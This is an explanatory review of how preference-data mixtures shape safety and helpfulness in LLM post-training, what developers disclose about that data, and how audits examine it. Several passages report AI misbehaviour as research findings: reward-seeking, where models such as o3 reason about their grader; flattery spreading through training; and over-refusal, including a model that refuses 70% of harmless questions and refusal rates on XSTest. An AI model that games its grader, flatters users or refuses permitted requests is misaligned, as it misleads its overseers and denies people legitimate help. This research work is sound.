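$$\frac{\text{safety after both stages}-\text{safety after helpfulness training only}}{\text{safety after safety training only}-\text{safety after helpfulness training only}}$$

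The effect of safety training mostly survived later helpfulness training, averaging 0.84 on a scale where 0 means the effect was erased and 1 means it was undamaged. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training. The penalty for moving away from the reference model can't easily explain this difference, because it applied in the same way at every stage.

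Training order therefore had a large effect, but it didn't remove the conflict between safety and helpfulness. Across all the training configurations, gains in safety came with roughly proportional losses in helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training on both goals at once did no better and gave a result near the same line, but this may be because it had far fewer usable pairs. The line is a limit only for the methods Plaut tried, since GPT-5.1 scored 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness on the same tasks, and the training data included its attempts.

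The study covers one benchmark and four fairly small models. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the effects of safety training lasted only because the helpfulness training was weak.

### Bad labels and unmeasured behavior

Choosing better proportions can't add information that the labels lack. For example, no share of Anthropic's red-team comparisons could have taught a model much about explaining a refusal. Adaptive mixing can make the problem worse, because a specialist trained on faulty labels sets a faulty target. The method then gives that subset more weight until the generalist matches the target.

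A developer also chooses proportions by looking at test results, so a behavior that no test measures doesn't affect the choice. When Liang and colleagues built their preference vectors from RLHF models, the combined Llama 3.1 8B model scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness than the DPO version. A developer who looked only at those two scores would have picked it, even though it refused 70% of harmless questions.

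Training can spread such behavior even when nobody rewards it on purpose. Suppose $t(x,y)$ measures some trait of a response, such as flattery. From the formula for the best possible model $\pi^*$, weak optimization changes the trait's average level on a prompt by approximately

$$\Delta \bar t \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(t,r)$$

where the covariance is taken over the reference model's responses. This extends the earlier result about agreement with false claims to any trait. The reward model may be scoring something else entirely, such as clarity, that flattering responses happen to have more of.

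*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to study how traits spread when they are correlated with what is rewarded. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on a hidden quality. A trait positively correlated with that quality spread, and a negatively correlated trait declined. A trait that appeared in none of the responses could not spread. Changing the proportions of a mixture changes these correlations, including those for traits the developer has not thought to measure.

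Variety in training may favor one such trait, reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to get a high reward. In the toy model of reinforcement learning in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety can make it dominant even when it is very rare at the start. For example, if ten environments each take a tenth of the training, a trick that works in only one of them earns its reward a tenth of the time, while figuring out what the grader rewards can succeed in all ten.

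Some evidence suggests that reward-seeking grows during real training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier work in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned about its grader more as training progressed, in a run without safety training. A single run can't show whether more variety would have strengthened the effect. The toy model's prediction is also about reinforcement learning and may not hold for DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, where the model never acts to earn a reward.

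## What developers disclose about their preference data

Companies disclose little about the preference data behind their main commercial models, so outsiders don't know its proportions. Some research papers and open releases give exact counts, and a few developers publish every preference pair.

To reconstruct a mixture, a reader would need the names of the subsets, the number of pairs in each, and the shares used in training. They would also need the annotators' instructions and the results of other mixtures to understand why the developer chose it. The table compares two detailed early disclosures.

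| Information | Anthropic's 2022 dataset | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subset names | Yes | Yes |
| Pairs in each subset | Yes, for each tranche | Only for public datasets |
| Shares used in training | Yes, for the main reward model experiments | Clear for the safety reward model, ambiguous for the helpfulness one |
| Annotator instructions | Described in detail | Outlined |
| Results of other mixtures | Yes, for reward models | For six amounts of safety data, but not for the reward models' mixtures |

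### Llama 2 and later open models

Meta's table of preference data for Llama 2 has seven rows for public data, with separate counts for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness subsets. The table combines Meta's own 1,418,091 helpfulness and safety comparisons in a single row, so it does not show how many there were of each.

Safety data from Meta and Anthropic made up 90% of the safety reward model's training mixture, but this doesn't show how much safety data Meta had, because the ratio is compatible with any amount. If Meta had 100,000 safety comparisons, they would be 7% of its own data, and the reward model would have trained on about 160,000 pairs. With 400,000, the figures would be 28% and about 493,000.

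It is also unclear how much each public dataset contributed to the helpfulness reward model. Meta "uniformly sampled" this data, which could mean that every pair had an equal chance of selection or that every dataset did. About 69% of the public pairs came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If Meta drew on all seven public datasets, StackExchange would have supplied 69% of the public sample under the first reading and 14% under the second.

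For Llama 3, Meta published a table of percentages instead of counts. About 82% of the comparisons were general English conversations, and the rest covered coding, other languages, and reasoning and tool use. The table has no row for safety, although Meta tested many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data for Llama 3. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

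The developers of Olmo 3 published far more, including the size of each preference subset, the models that generated the responses, and the pairs themselves. This release allowed Blank and colleagues to retrain the model on one subset at a time and to reverse the labels. SmolLM 3's developers also named the two Qwen3 models that generated part of its preference data.

Such openness is unusual even among models that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also describes a Swiss national model released with its weights, data and training code, so the standard can be met.

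### What the transparency index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The table shows the share of indicators that each of five companies met in three areas. Data acquisition covers where the data came from, data properties covers its size, composition and availability, and model behavior policy covers what the company wants the model to do.

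| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Model behavior policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 75% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 67% |

Apart from IBM, these companies disclose much more about how their models should behave than about the data used to train that behavior. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI met none of the five indicators for data properties. All three have since released newer models, which these scores don't cover.

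The index measures openness about preference data only indirectly. One indicator covers disclosure of the instructions given to people who produced new training data, and another covers disclosure of the mix of domains across all the data. No indicator covers the share of each preference subset, so even IBM's perfect scores don't guarantee that a reader could work out its mixture.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of the drop may come from changes to the index, because Wan and colleagues added 55 indicators and left only nine unchanged. But companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

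Companies sometimes publish more about their experiments than about their products. OpenAI's paper on rule-based rewards gives the exact number of safety prompts of each kind used for its test models, but the company's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it released to the public, gives no weights for the reward signals.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it covers preference data. But developers don't have to disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources".

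The template asks for different details depending on where the data came from.

| Source of preference data | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Public dataset | A name and link if the dataset is large, otherwise a general description |
| Private dataset from another company, without a license from the rightsholders | A name if the dataset is publicly known, otherwise a general description |
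| Users' interactions with the model | Whether the developer trained on them |
| Responses or feedback from an AI model | The AI model's name if it is on the market, otherwise information about it |
| Comparisons by people the developer hired | A description in words |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the combined size of all public datasets used for the same kind of content. For a model trained on 1 trillion tokens of public text datasets, that threshold is 30 billion tokens. Anthropic's preference dataset has about 37 million tokens, estimated from Meta's averages and counting one response per pair, so a developer could use all of it without naming it.

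The size categories are just as coarse. For text, a developer reports whether the data from all stages of training totals less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Llama 2's pretraining used 2 trillion tokens, while Meta's preference data came to a little over 1 billion, again counting one response per pair. The total would stay in the middle category even if Meta had used a thousand times as much preference data.

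For delta learning pairs, a developer would have to name both models if they were on the market, but would not have to say which one wrote the chosen responses. Blank and colleagues' test with reversed labels showed that this detail can matter a great deal.

The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five published summaries by January 12, 2026. None came from a major developer, though many major developers had released updated models. The search predates EU enforcement, which began in August 2026 and carries fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

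### Reasons for secrecy

Competition is an obvious reason to keep a mixture private. The Commission designed its template to protect trade secrets, including how developers curate their data. Wan and colleagues answer that companies in the same industry make very different choices about disclosure, and that IBM met every indicator on data, computing power and other resources. But IBM may have less to lose, because it sells mainly to businesses and doesn't depend on having the most capable chatbot.

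Disclosing only a subset's percentage would not help a competitor much. The best percentage depends on the examples, the size of the model and the earlier stages of training, and a competitor would need all of these to copy the result. For the same reason, outsiders would learn little from the percentage alone.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from disclosing their training data, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. This is a weaker reason to hide preference proportions, since nobody could tell from the number of safety pairs which books a company copied. But some preference datasets contain text by members of the public, such as posts from Reddit and StackExchange. Naming the models that wrote the responses could also reveal that a company had trained on a competitor's output.

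Publishing results for the mixtures a company rejected carries a different legal risk, because the results might show that the company knew of a safer option and didn't use it. The company could reduce this risk by giving the results to an outside auditor in confidence.

Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding some of the information the index asks for. Publishing the red-team prompts in preference data could help attackers, and a detailed breakdown of the data might show which harms the training had neglected. Developers could publish the total numbers of helpfulness and safety pairs without revealing the prompts or the neglected harms.

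Some companies gave more practical reasons for not submitting a report to the index. One said it was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that serve businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers. Preference data counts should also take little work to report, because a developer needs them to set up the training run.

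### What audits of the data can show

A subset's name and size aren't enough to tell what a model will learn from it, but anyone who has the data can examine it directly. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 conversations, a tenth of Anthropic's harmlessness subset, and classified the versions annotators had preferred.

| Type of preferred conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model declines or explains the problem | 11.8% |
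| Unhelpful: the model misunderstands, repeats the request or writes nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the model complies or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

This supports Bai and colleagues' view that the subset teaches little about how to answer a harmful request well. Only one person labeled each conversation, so some labels may be debatable, but the acceptable group is small enough that those labels probably don't change the conclusion.

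The team also trained three older models on different versions of Anthropic's dataset, using SFT and then DPO. One version contained only the helpfulness subset, one was the full dataset, and one left out every pair whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table shows how often the models refused the safe and harmful prompts in XSTest, based on a search for stock refusal phrases.

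| Training data | GPT-2 Large: safe / harmful | Pythia 2.8B: safe / harmful | OPT 2.7B: safe / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 1.4% | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Full dataset | 33.7% / 61.2% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 26.0% / 62.5% |
| Without identity terms | 23.2% / 49.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

The averages hide large differences between groups of people. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness subset, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness subset, an imbalance that can't be seen from the overall share of safety data.

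Reading thousands of conversations takes a lot of work, and readers tend to find the problems they expect. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed an automated audit that doesn't need a list of problems to look for. It works in three steps:

1. A language model converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method subtracts one response's list from the other's, then trains a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the difference using 32 features. On average, only four of them are active for any one pair.
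2. Another language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers check the description against other pairs and discard it if it doesn't fit.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features captured about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict about annotators' choices. The method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that has a language model write principles to explain the data.

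The same trait was often favored in one dataset and disfavored in another. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points, but in data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, and users often voted for toxic content over a justified refusal. Training on the two datasets would therefore push a model in opposite directions on many of the same prompts. Movva and colleagues warn that when developers mix such preferences, they may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

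The researchers then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, without changing the dataset's share of the mixture. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no measurable loss on the benchmark's other tests.

Knowing the annotators' instructions isn't enough either, because annotators can only express preferences about differences between the responses they see. Annotators for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately different values, so they differed more in content.

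The method finds correlations, not the reasons for people's choices, and a short description rarely captures a feature completely. Outsiders can't use the method to audit the private preference data behind commercial models, because it requires access to that data.

### Why behavior doesn't reveal the mixture

Testing a released model may not reveal its preference mixture, because different mixtures can produce similar behavior. Pythia refused 16% of safe prompts after training on Anthropic's full dataset and 17% after training without the identity terms. Olmo 3 gave way to objections about as often after DPO on 75,000 delta learning pairs as after DPO on the full mixture. The same data can also produce different behavior in different models. Three models trained on the full Anthropic dataset refused between 16% and 34% of safe prompts.

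The earlier example of a borderline prompt shows why. Safety annotators preferred the refusal 80% of the time and helpfulness annotators 10%, so a safety share of 50% gave a learned preference for refusing of 45%. A safety share of 70% would give the same 45% if safety annotators preferred the refusal only 60% of the time. Testing more prompts doesn't solve the problem, because annotators' preferences may differ from prompt to prompt.

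Outsiders don't know the learned preference. They see only the final refusal rate, which also depends on the reference model and on $\beta$. A model could refuse half the time because its reference model did, or because it learned from annotators who slightly preferred refusals. SFT data, later reinforcement learning and the system prompt can also change the rate.

Outsiders can learn more when a developer releases the model from before and after DPO. They can then compute the implicit score $s_\theta$ for any response, up to the constant factor $\beta$, and test whether DPO made the model favor refusals, agreement or longer answers. They still can't tell which subsets produced those preferences or how large the subsets were.
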